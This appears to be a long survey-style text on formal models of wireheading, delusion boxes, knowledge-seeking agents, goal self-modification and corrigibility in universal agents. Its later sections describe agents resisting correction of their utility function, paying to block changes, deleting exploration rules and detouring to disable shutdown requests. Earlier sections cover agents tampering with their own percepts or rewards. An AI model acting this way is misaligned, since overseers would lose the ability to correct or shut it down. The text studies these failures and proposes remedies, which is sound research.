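Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard (2012) also notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The lack of complete proofs matters more for Statement 4 than for Statement 1, where the argument rests mostly on the inequality.

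Statement 4 also concerns an unusual agent, one that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau have it predict the results of its actions from the truth instead of its beliefs, but still score histories with the original prior. It resembles a teacher who knows the subject and chooses the lessons that will inform a pupil most quickly. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving the same way. Their argument does not show this, but in their discussion they still state the conclusion for the learning agent. Orseau later said that he had proved a convergence result for the knowledge-seeking agent in a separate paper, though only the deterministic case really worked.

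The word "consistently" weakens the claim further, because it allows the agent to use the box often, just not all the time. The agent even has a reason to try the box, because seeing how it works rules out all the programs that describe a world without one. In Statements 1 to 3, the claim is simply that the other agents will use the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent does well because it cannot get a high score from observations it has chosen in advance. Its score is also harder to tamper with than a reward, since reward passes through the filter on its way to the agent, while the agent calculates $-\rho(h)$ on its own side of the filter. But this protection is not enough, because the agents that seek a goal or correct predictions also calculate their own scores and still do badly when offered the box. They can get a high score from observations they have chosen in advance.

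Even so, the argument relies on parts of the agent being protected. If the filter could also write to memory, it could insert a long, improbable history that never happened, and $-\rho(h)$ would score that history as a great deal of knowledge. The agent would know that the entries were false when it ordered the change, but the same change could erase its record of ordering it. Orseau's reason assumes that the agent remembers what it inserted. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code in the second half of their paper, but the argument for Statement 4 comes earlier.

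The argument also depends on what the box can compute. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the argument works if the box cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability and the agent cannot already predict its environment. An agent with a coin-tossing box would not know which observation it was about to insert. Each toss would contradict about half of the programs that had predicted a particular sequence, so $\rho(h)$ would keep falling although the agent learned nothing useful. Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent may treat noise as information.

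An agent with unlimited computing power can work out the output of any program it writes before the delusion box runs it, so it already knows what it would insert. This may not be true of a machine that engineers could build. A machine with limited computing power can write a short program, such as one that generates digits through a long calculation, without knowing what the next digit will be. If it measured knowledge by how badly it had predicted its observations, it could surprise itself indefinitely with such a program, even without a coin in the box.

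### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard also objects on practical grounds that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function and horizon are very specialized, so its resistance to the box is of little help to someone who wants an agent that drives a car or looks after a patient. He adds that the agent might take harmful steps to gain knowledge that its designers never intended it to take. Ring and Orseau's recommendation does not address this problem, because an agent that pursues its goal without deceiving itself may still have a goal that nobody else would want it to pursue.

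Hibbard instead defines utility in terms of the agent's model of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives the example of Hibbard's dogs, who are out of sight, but Hibbard is content because they are probably resting in the kitchen. A picture of happy dogs would not be a substitute, because it would make it harder to know how they really were.

The agent first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history, allowing for both how well the program fits and how simple it is. It then scores the hidden states of that program:

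$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states, $P(z\mid h,q)$ is the sequence's probability under the model after the history $h$, and $u_q$ is the sequence's utility. The agent still uses the history, but as evidence about the world rather than as the thing it is trying to improve.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable with two possible values keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. The agent normally sees the variable on a display, but it can turn on a delusion box and choose what the display shows.

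With the box off, the agent can be right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. An agent scored on the display could raise this to 1 by making the display agree with every guess. Hibbard's agent is scored on the variable in its model, and the model predicts that the agent will lose track of the variable if it covers the display. Its average utility would then fall to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

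The agent has to learn that the variable differs from the display. If it turns on the box for a step or two, changes the display and turns the box off again, the old value usually comes back, so something other than the display must have stored it. Hibbard gives the agent a training period for such experiments before it switches to its permanent utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that the agent could use the knowledge-seeking utility $-\rho(h)$ as its temporary utility function during training.

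Hibbard proves that the agent avoids the box in a similar example, but does not prove it for a general class of agents. The agent has an incentive to keep watching because the world is partly random. If everything followed fixed rules, an agent with an accurate model could predict the variable without looking, and would lose nothing by covering the display. The designers must also describe what they care about before they know what model the agent will learn. A utility function that rewards John Smith's good health is useless if nothing in the model matches John Smith. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in every environment, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write suitable descriptions.

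Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's reasoning into a short theorem. If utility depends only on the world beyond the agent's sensors, the state of the sensors drops out of the calculation, and the agent gains nothing directly by corrupting them. They also show that a utility function over the whole state of the world lacks this guarantee, because that state includes the sensors and the function can reward a state in which they always report success. Designers therefore have to separate the sensors from the rest of the world in the agent's model, which may be difficult if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

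*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines the same difficulty in a grid where an agent collects diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Because it can also clear the lens, the real diamonds may come back into view, so a model trained to predict future observations has to keep track of them. If no future observation could reveal the real diamonds, training would not push the model to represent them.

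Even a model that represents the diamonds may do so in a form the reward function was not written for. One version of a model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the original version would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The paper shows that agents can be designed to have no incentive to alter their own predictive models, but it assumes that a model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It leaves agents with intrinsic goals, such as curiosity, for future work, so it does not settle whether Statement 4 is correct.

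All these proposals need an accurate model of the things the designers value. In *Save the Princess*, Heinisch proves that a universal agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box, but the proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which the agent could build one and have given that outcome no value. A commenter objected that when the world is at least as complex as the agent, the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The agent then applies its utility function to approximations chosen because they predict its percepts, and these may be wrong about the things the designers value.

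In a short 2013 note, Hibbard argued that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. He gave the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves. That is true of errors that affect what the agent can predict. But the commenter's objection also covers models that predict every percept correctly and misdescribe something the agent never observes. More observation of the same kind would not correct those models.

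## Why the first knowledge-seeking agent could be captured by noise

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent treats an improbable history as a sign that it has learned something. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed this idea. It presented the agent as fully autonomous, because no teacher has to define its rewards, and proved that with suitable horizon functions the agent eventually explores its world as well as possible. But the agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same percepts. In a world with randomness, an observation can be improbable even though the agent learns nothing from it.

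### Surprise without knowledge

In a deterministic world, every hypothesis gives a percept a probability of either 1 or 0. If the agent's overall probability for a percept is 0.5, its hypotheses must make different predictions, and at least half of their weight will disappear whatever happens next. An improbable percept therefore always rules out some hypotheses.

This is no longer true once hypotheses can be probabilistic. Aslanides writes the agent's overall probability for a percept $e$ as

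$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percept. The total can be low because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis itself makes the percept unlikely. The 2011 agent cannot tell uncertainty from noise, because its utility depends only on $\xi$. One version of the agent, Square-KSA, has the utility $-\xi$. Another, Shannon-KSA, has the utility $-\log_2\xi$, which measures surprise in bits. Both are called entropy-seeking agents.

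Suppose an agent is in a room with a fair coin and a closed door. It has two hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.5. Under one, the room behind the door is red, and under the other, it is blue. The coin is fair under both. Tossing the coin and opening the door each bring 1 bit of surprise, because the agent gives every outcome a probability of 0.5. But only opening the door reveals which hypothesis is true, since both still have a probability of 0.5 after the toss.

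With a single coin, Shannon-KSA is indifferent to opening the door, because ten steps bring 10 bits of surprise whether it tosses the coin ten times or spends one of the steps on the door. If it can toss two coins at once, each toss brings 2 bits and opening the door would reduce its total by one bit, so it tosses coins forever. Noise captures the agent when the noise brings more surprise per step than exploring does, which is why Aslanides specifies a noise source with enough equally likely outputs.

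In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well consider this "self-delusion". The agent would have found a stream of percepts that score well but tell it nothing about the world, which is what Ring and Orseau had said a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid. Strictly speaking, though, an agent that watches an ordinary television does not rewrite its percepts.

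### Rewarding the change in belief

Two years later, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced an agent called KL-KSA, whose utility is information gain. It measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true, before and after each percept, and scores the difference:

$$u(e)=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w\mid e),\qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu$$

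The entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, is 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight and 1 bit when two hypotheses have equal weight. Opening the door reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, for a gain of 1 bit, while tossing the coin leaves it at 1 bit, for a gain of 0.

Before it acts, the agent has to work out how much information it can expect. Aslanides derives the expected gain from one percept as

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u]=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

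The middle expression gives the agent its name. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much better $\nu$ would predict the next percept than the agent's mixture of hypotheses does, if $\nu$ were true. Rearranging the sum gives the expression on the right, which is easier to interpret. It is the surprise the agent expects minus the surprise that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true.

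| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Surprise left if the agent knew its world (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss two coins at once | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Look behind the door again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KL-KSA still explores random processes when it can learn something about them. If it knew that a coin was biased but not which way, it would toss the coin to find out. Suppose it thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. The first toss brings 1 bit of expected surprise, of which 0.47 would remain if it knew the bias, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Later tosses give less and less information on average, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias.

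The idea of rewarding information gain is older than KL-KSA. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995, and defines the gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. Gain can also be defined as the fall in entropy, which can give a different value. If new evidence takes an agent from 90 per cent confidence in one of two hypotheses to 50 per cent, its gain is 0.74 bits measured by divergence but −0.53 bits measured by the fall in entropy, because its entropy rises. The two definitions agree on average, and the agent plans using averages, so it makes the same choices under either.

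Changing the utility would not help an agent that had only deterministic hypotheses. If every hypothesis predicts a definite series of heads and tails, there is no noise to subtract from surprise, so information gain equals surprise. Each toss then seems to reveal a little more about which series is true. KL-KSA can dismiss the coin only because one of its hypotheses is that the coin is random.

### A delusion box with a coin in it

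The same calculation applies to the coin-tossing delusion box. If the box replaces each observation with eight random bits, Shannon-KSA would need a real-world experiment with 256 equally likely results to get as much surprise, so it leaves the box on.

KL-KSA may test the box for a while to find out whether the bits are random. Once all its remaining hypotheses imply that they are, the agent gains nothing more from the box but can still gain from any unanswered question about the world outside. The agent also has no reason to let the box add noise to real observations. If the box reversed the observed colour of the room behind the door one time in ten, opening the door would provide only 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

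KL-KSA still depends on having its beliefs outside the environment, much as the 2011 agent depends on a protected memory. A machine that could edit the weights it gives to hypotheses might put all the weight on an arbitrary one, and the fall in entropy would look like a great discovery.

### What KL-KSA learns, and under which assumptions

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They define the agent for any countable set of probabilistic hypotheses and any prior over them, but focus on the set of all computable probabilistic environments with a universal prior.

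Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, contrast this last result with AIXI, which generally does not learn the results of actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff. KL-KSA does better because it values information. If two of its leading hypotheses disagreed about an untried action, that disagreement alone would make the action worth trying. As the expected information gain from every course of action shrinks towards zero, the leading hypotheses must therefore come to agree about all of them.

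The agent's hypotheses need not agree about everything. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment today can distinguish it from the hypothesis that they will stay green, so the agent may never settle on a single theory even though its predictions become accurate.

The guarantee of learning also requires realizability, which means that the true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses. Without this condition, noise can capture KL-KSA too. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time and that it does so 60 per cent of the time. Runs of heads favour one hypothesis and runs of tails favour the other, but neither stays ahead permanently. Whenever the two hypotheses return to equal weight, the agent expects to gain about 0.03 bits of information from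 the next toss. If it has nothing better to learn, it can go on tossing forever, always expecting to find out which of two false hypotheses is true. AIXI's hypotheses include a fair coin, but a machine smaller than its world may lack an accurate hypothesis about some noisy part of it.

Entropy-seeking agents can also go wrong when the only chance event is whether another percept arrives. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action reveals which of two worlds the agent is in, but has a 90 per cent chance of ending the history before the agent sees the result. The other action ends the history half of the time and otherwise shows the same percept in both worlds. If the agent leaves the probability of the history ending out of its calculation, it chooses the uninformative action, which scores 0.5 against 0.43 for the informative one. Rescaling the percept probabilities so that they add up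 to 1 removes the error.

The ideal KL-KSA is incomputable, like AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that with a finite horizon, a limit-computable policy can come within any chosen margin of the best value, for both KL-KSA and the entropy-seeking agents. Ignoring noise therefore doesn't make KL-KSA any harder to compute by this measure, though the ideal is still far from a program that finishes.

### The noisy tile

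Aslanides and colleagues compared the agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified universal agents in a web browser. In the standard set-up, the agent moves around a maze on a 10 × 10 grid and sees only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles is a wall. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. The knowledge-seeking agents don't seek reward, so the experimenters scored them on how much of the maze they visited, averaged over 50 runs.

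In the "Hooked on noise" experiment, the maze also had a tile that produced random percepts. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored as usual.

The dispenser had a similar effect in mazes without the noisy tile, because its payouts were random. In one version, the agent knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. The entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the payouts, which gave them about 0.8 bits of surprise per step, while KL-KSA wandered at random because every action had zero value for it. KL-KSA explored only slightly more than the others.

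In another version, the agent also had to learn the layout of the maze and how often each tile gave a reward. KL-KSA did much better than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

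The noise that captured Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA was at the dispenser, where the reward also was. Staying there was a failure of exploration, but it was the right behavior for a reward-seeking agent. Aslanides had no good explanation for why both agents collected considerably more reward than the simplified AIXI in the version with a known maze.

The agents needed several approximations to run at all:

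- **Fewer hypotheses.** In the version with a known maze, the agent considered only 100 possible worlds, one for each tile where the dispenser might be. Listing every possible layout was out of the question, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion. In the version with an unknown maze, the agent estimated each tile separately.
- **Short, sampled planning.** The agent looked six steps ahead and sampled 600 possible futures instead of calculating all of them. It discounted each later step by 1 per cent, so about 94 per cent of the total weight lay beyond its planning horizon.
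- **Limits on utility.** The planning method has to know the highest and lowest possible scores. Square-KSA's utility lies between −1 and 0, and KL-KSA cannot gain more information than its initial entropy. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so the programmers had to choose one arbitrarily.

The results show that the difference between surprise and information gain persists under these approximations. They don't show that KL-KSA can recognise noise in an unfamiliar world, because the programmers gave the agents models designed for these mazes. In the version with a known maze, an agent already knows how every tile behaves except for the location of the dispenser. The agent's computation was also completely safe, since nothing in the maze could affect the browser.

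### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

KL-KSA's thoroughness makes it useful to designers of reward-seeking agents. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, usually plans as AIXI does. When the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it follows KL-KSA's policy for a limited number of steps. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. As a result, BayesExp is asymptotically optimal, at least on average over time. In any computable environment, it eventually collects about as much reward as possible from wherever it is.

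Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this guarantee is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, without averaging over time, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. In the second case they call the agent "incapacitated" and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen, because an advanced agent that has lost every means of destroying itself must have lost many other abilities too.

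The proof relies on the fact that, for any action, some computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has tried the action one more time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that gave up on the action would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that world. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every action, and every computable plan of any fixed length, infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

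The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. A slightly weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp and Inq, another agent that explores the way KL-KSA does, try everything even if the assumption is false.

AIXI avoids being captured by noise because it can stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though it may never switch. At the beginning, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe. After a failure at step 100, trying again has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so AIXI sticks to the safe action. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

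The theorem applies to agents that are guaranteed to collect as much reward as possible, so it doesn't cover KL-KSA. The prospect of endless reward has no special attraction for an agent that seeks only information. KL-KSA also has a reason for caution that the theorem doesn't account for, because a trap would deprive it of everything it might have learned later.

That reason weakens as the agent learns more. Suppose a button is equally likely to be harmless or to turn every future observation blank, and the agent can find out only by pressing it. Pressing the button gives the agent 1 bit of information. If there are 20 bits to be learned elsewhere, the agent would lose 10 of them on average by pressing it first, so it explores the rest of the world instead. But once it has learned nearly everything else, it has almost no information left to lose. If it discounts the future even slightly,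 it will press the button.

The proof that KL-KSA avoids traps does not rule this out, because it covers actions the agent knows will lead to a trap, not actions that only might. The proof that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of its actions does not rule it out either, since all its predictions will be correct in a world where every action produces a blank screen. BayesExp has even less reason to be careful, because it explores in bursts and does not count information it would lose after the current burst.

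Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that also explores more when it expects to gain more information, but lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Its safety depends on the mentor, who must avoid dangerous actions but doesn't need to be able to recognise every dangerous plan the agent might have tried.

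## When would a rational agent rewrite its own goals?

An agent that can edit its own code could swap a difficult goal for an easy one. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would avoid doing so, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only if the agent evaluates the future in a particular way. Their safety result still treats much of the agent as separate from its environment, and a later paper showed that the result also depends on the agent choosing its actions perfectly.

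### Actions that choose the next policy

In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part:

$$a_t=(\breve a_t,\;p_{t+1})$$

Here $\breve a_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that always names its present policy never modifies itself. In another version of the model, the agent names a utility function instead, and its next policy is whichever policy is best according to that function.

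The two versions allow almost the same changes. For any policy, some utility function assigns maximum utility to the actions that policy would take and zero to all others. An agent can therefore adopt the policy by adopting that function.

The agent has to choose from a list of names because no list could name every policy. A policy specifies which name to pick after each history, so there are always more policies than names. If the names are computer programs, for example, uncomputable policies have no name. To address this, the paper proves that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

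The model lets the agent make any change that has a name, at any step and without penalty. This deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do. If an agent would not misuse an unlimited ability to modify itself, a less capable agent of the same kind should be safe too.

### Three ways to value the future

The agent's utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the most any agent can get.

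To decide whether to change itself, an agent has to predict what its later self will do and judge the results by some standard. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
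- A **realistic** agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's present utility function and policy, and $u'$ and $\pi'$ the ones it will have after the action $a$. The value of taking that action after the history $h$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]\\ Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]\\ Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]\end{aligned}$$

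where $\mathbb{E}_e$ averages over the next percept, and $V$ is the value of everything after it, calculated in the same way.

Suppose a chess agent can set its utility function to "return 1", and that it currently averages 0.6 per step by playing well. After the change, every result would have a utility of 1, so the agent would play carelessly and average only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

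| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of switching to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent expects one last good move, worth 0.6, followed by careless play worth 0.9, for a total of 1.5. Everitt and colleagues score what an agent actually goes on to do with its original utility function. By that measure, the switch is worth 1.5 whatever the agent believes.

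### Theorems 14, 15 and 16

Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that returns 1 for everything. The agent then receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most any policy can achieve. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees how its policy will change, because it will accept losing at chess if its new utility function gives losses the maximum score.

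After the change, the agent has no reason to prefer one chess move to another. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and becomes hard to stop. In a milder case, it does not care whether anyone switches it off. The paper does not work out which would happen, but the value the agent gives to death must affect the outcome. If death counts as 0, as it does for AIXI, an agent that gets 1 for every step it survives has a strong reason to stay alive.

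According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two actions that differ only in the policy they name, because it assumes that its present policy will continue. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful change, and it might damage its own circuits by accident.

Everitt and colleagues observe that agents built with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant. AIXI is one such agent. In the earlier lever example, it valued smashing its processor at 1.6 because it expected to go on choosing the best action, whereas a realistic agent would have valued this at only 0.6. An accurate model of the world is not enough to make an agent realistic, because a robot might know that a patch will rewrite its code and still calculate values as if its policy would stay the same.

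Theorem 16 shows that self-modification is safe for a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal. At every later step, the agent's current policy will choose an action as good as the one its first policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function.

The proof starts with an agent whose current policy is optimal by the original standard. Suppose it is considering a new policy that would do worse after some percept. It could make the same move in the world and keep its current policy, which would do at least as well after every percept and better after that one, so naming the worse policy cannot be the best action. The next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies at each later step.

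The theorem assumes that the agent gives every percept a probability above zero. Otherwise, a policy that went wrong only after a percept the agent considered impossible would seem as good as the original. The theorem also covers only histories that can arise from the agent's own choices, so a later policy may be terrible after a history that those choices rule out.

Hibbard proved a weaker version in 2012, for an agent that changes its policy only when the change is a strict improvement. An ignorant agent with that rule would also keep its policy, since it never sees a change as an improvement. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still replace its code with a faster program that behaves the same way, and its designers don't need to punish self-modification to keep it safe.

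Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents maximize exactly the paper's measure of performance. The useful part of the result is the contrast with the other two types of agent. Omohundro's argument requires an agent that can predict what a modification will do and judges the outcome by its present goal.

### What Theorem 16 keeps outside the world

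The theorem assumes modification independence, meaning that the agent's beliefs and utility functions depend on its moves in the world and its percepts, but not on the policies or utility functions it has named. The agent therefore assumes that its code affects the world only through its moves.

This fails if somebody can inspect the code. Suppose a robot has two steps left. It can earn 0.2 at the first and 0.5 at the second, or accept a payment of 1 for installing a program that will waste the second step. The payer checks the installation, so the robot cannot take the money and keep its old program. Ignoring discounting, a realistic robot accepts, because 1 is more than the 0.7 it would otherwise earn. The trade is good by the robot's original standard, but its new policy then earns 0 when it could have earned 0.5, which Theorem 16 rules out. Omega, the trader that inspects another robot's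 memory, breaks the same assumption.

Hibbard explicitly states a similar condition, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Ring and Orseau had already studied agents whose environment can do both.

The agent in Theorem 16 must also know what each modification does. If a realistic agent didn't know that dropping an anvil would change its policy, it would value that action exactly as an ignorant agent does. Everitt and colleagues name learning about such consequences as an important next step, so their result describes what an agent would do if the anvil problem were already solved.

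The agent's beliefs and memory stay outside the environment throughout. Hibbard's reason for leaving beliefs out is that an agent that looks ahead to evaluate new beliefs has to predict the results with its present ones, so a more accurate model would not look more accurate. The agent has to improve its beliefs from its past percepts instead.

Protecting beliefs is crucial for a knowledge-seeking agent, though, because KL-KSA could fake a discovery by editing the weights of its hypotheses. Whether it would seems to depend on the same distinction that Everitt and colleagues draw for utility functions. An agent that calculates its information gain from whatever weights it has later is in effect hedonistic and would gain from the edit, while one that uses its original prior and real percepts would gain nothing. But the second agent would need an accurate record of those percepts, and if it could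 edit that record, it might erase it to learn everything again.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that percept tampering is a further gap. A realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but it may hack the chess program. If its utility function returns the reward, and the hack gives it a reward of 1 at every step, its current utility function values the hack at 10 and playing well at 6. Theorem 16 makes this problem worse, because the agent will preserve the goal that motivates the tampering.

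### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in its utility function and want to replace the function, the agent will see the replacement as a loss.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this result and later work on reward tampering to argue that an agent has a formally derived incentive to change any human process that stands between it and its goal. Theorem 16 does not prove that by itself, because in its model only the agent can change the utility function. Extending the theorem to changes made by others is a small step, however. If the agent expects a utility of 6 with its present function and 1.5 with the new one, it should be willing to give up to 4.5 to stop the change.

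The same problem affects agents designed to learn what people value. If learning works by replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to keep the first one. A designer can avoid this by using a single utility function that specifies how to interpret evidence about human wishes. The agent can then change its conclusions about those wishes without changing the function.

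Exploration is vulnerable too. Designers often make a learning agent pick a random action now and then, in case its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the chess agent moves at random 5 per cent of the time, and each random move lowers its reward by 0.4 on average. By its own estimate it loses 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total, so a realistic agent would delete the rule. It would also remove BayesExp's bursts of exploration, because it expects them to reduce its reward. A realistic agent that values information for its own sake has no such reason to stop exploring, so for realistic agents curiosity is more secure as part of the goal than as a rule added to the policy.

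In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. The model places the agent's goal inside the state of the world, so both the agent and people can change it. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers only forbid the agent from refusing a request, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger the request.

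The solution starts by letting the agent refuse any request at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. The designers then reward each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a_0$ is an action with refusal, $a_1$ is the same action with acceptance, and $Q_G$ is the value under the original goal. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 0.9 if the agent refuses requests and 0.5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 0.8. With a bonus of 0.05, going straight and accepting earns 0.95, going straight and refusing earns 0.9, and taking the detour earns at most 0.85, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

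The new goal also makes the agent care only about its immediate reward, which arrives after it has chosen an action but before it carries it out. Any change the action makes to the agent comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that, until a request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. In a grid experiment with an authorized and an unauthorized shutdown channel, the intended behaviour was to disable only the unauthorized one. Agents with the new goal usually did so, and agents trained in other ways almost never did.

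The proof still relies on an assumption similar to modification independence, that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent holds. Hudson expects this to be false in practice, because people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent. The agent must also lose something by disrupting the designated channel, or it has no reason to leave the channel alone.

### Agents that are only nearly rational

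Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model of Everitt and colleagues but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They consider an agent that chooses actions slightly worse than the best, one with a slightly wrong utility function, one with slightly wrong beliefs, and one that discounts the future too heavily. For each, they calculate how much value the agent could lose from a given step onwards, compared with the best it could still do.

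The table gives their worst-case limits for errors of size $\epsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent can get at most 10. For the impatient agent, the correct discount factor is 0.99, so it can get at most 100.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | $\min\left(\epsilon/\gamma^{\,t-1},\;1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
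| Wrong utility function | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | About 1.7 at every step |
| Too much discounting | Depends on both discount factors | About 87 out of 100 at every step |

An agent's performance can get steadily worse only if it chooses imperfectly. An agent with wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function still chooses perfectly according to them, so Theorem 16 applies and the agent keeps its errors without adding to them.

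A constant loss can still be very large. If the impatient agent can have either full utility for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and full utility forever after, it chooses the first. Under the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second is worth 93.2.

The exponential growth comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. An agent that tolerates an error of $\epsilon$ at step 1 can therefore accept a loss as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$.

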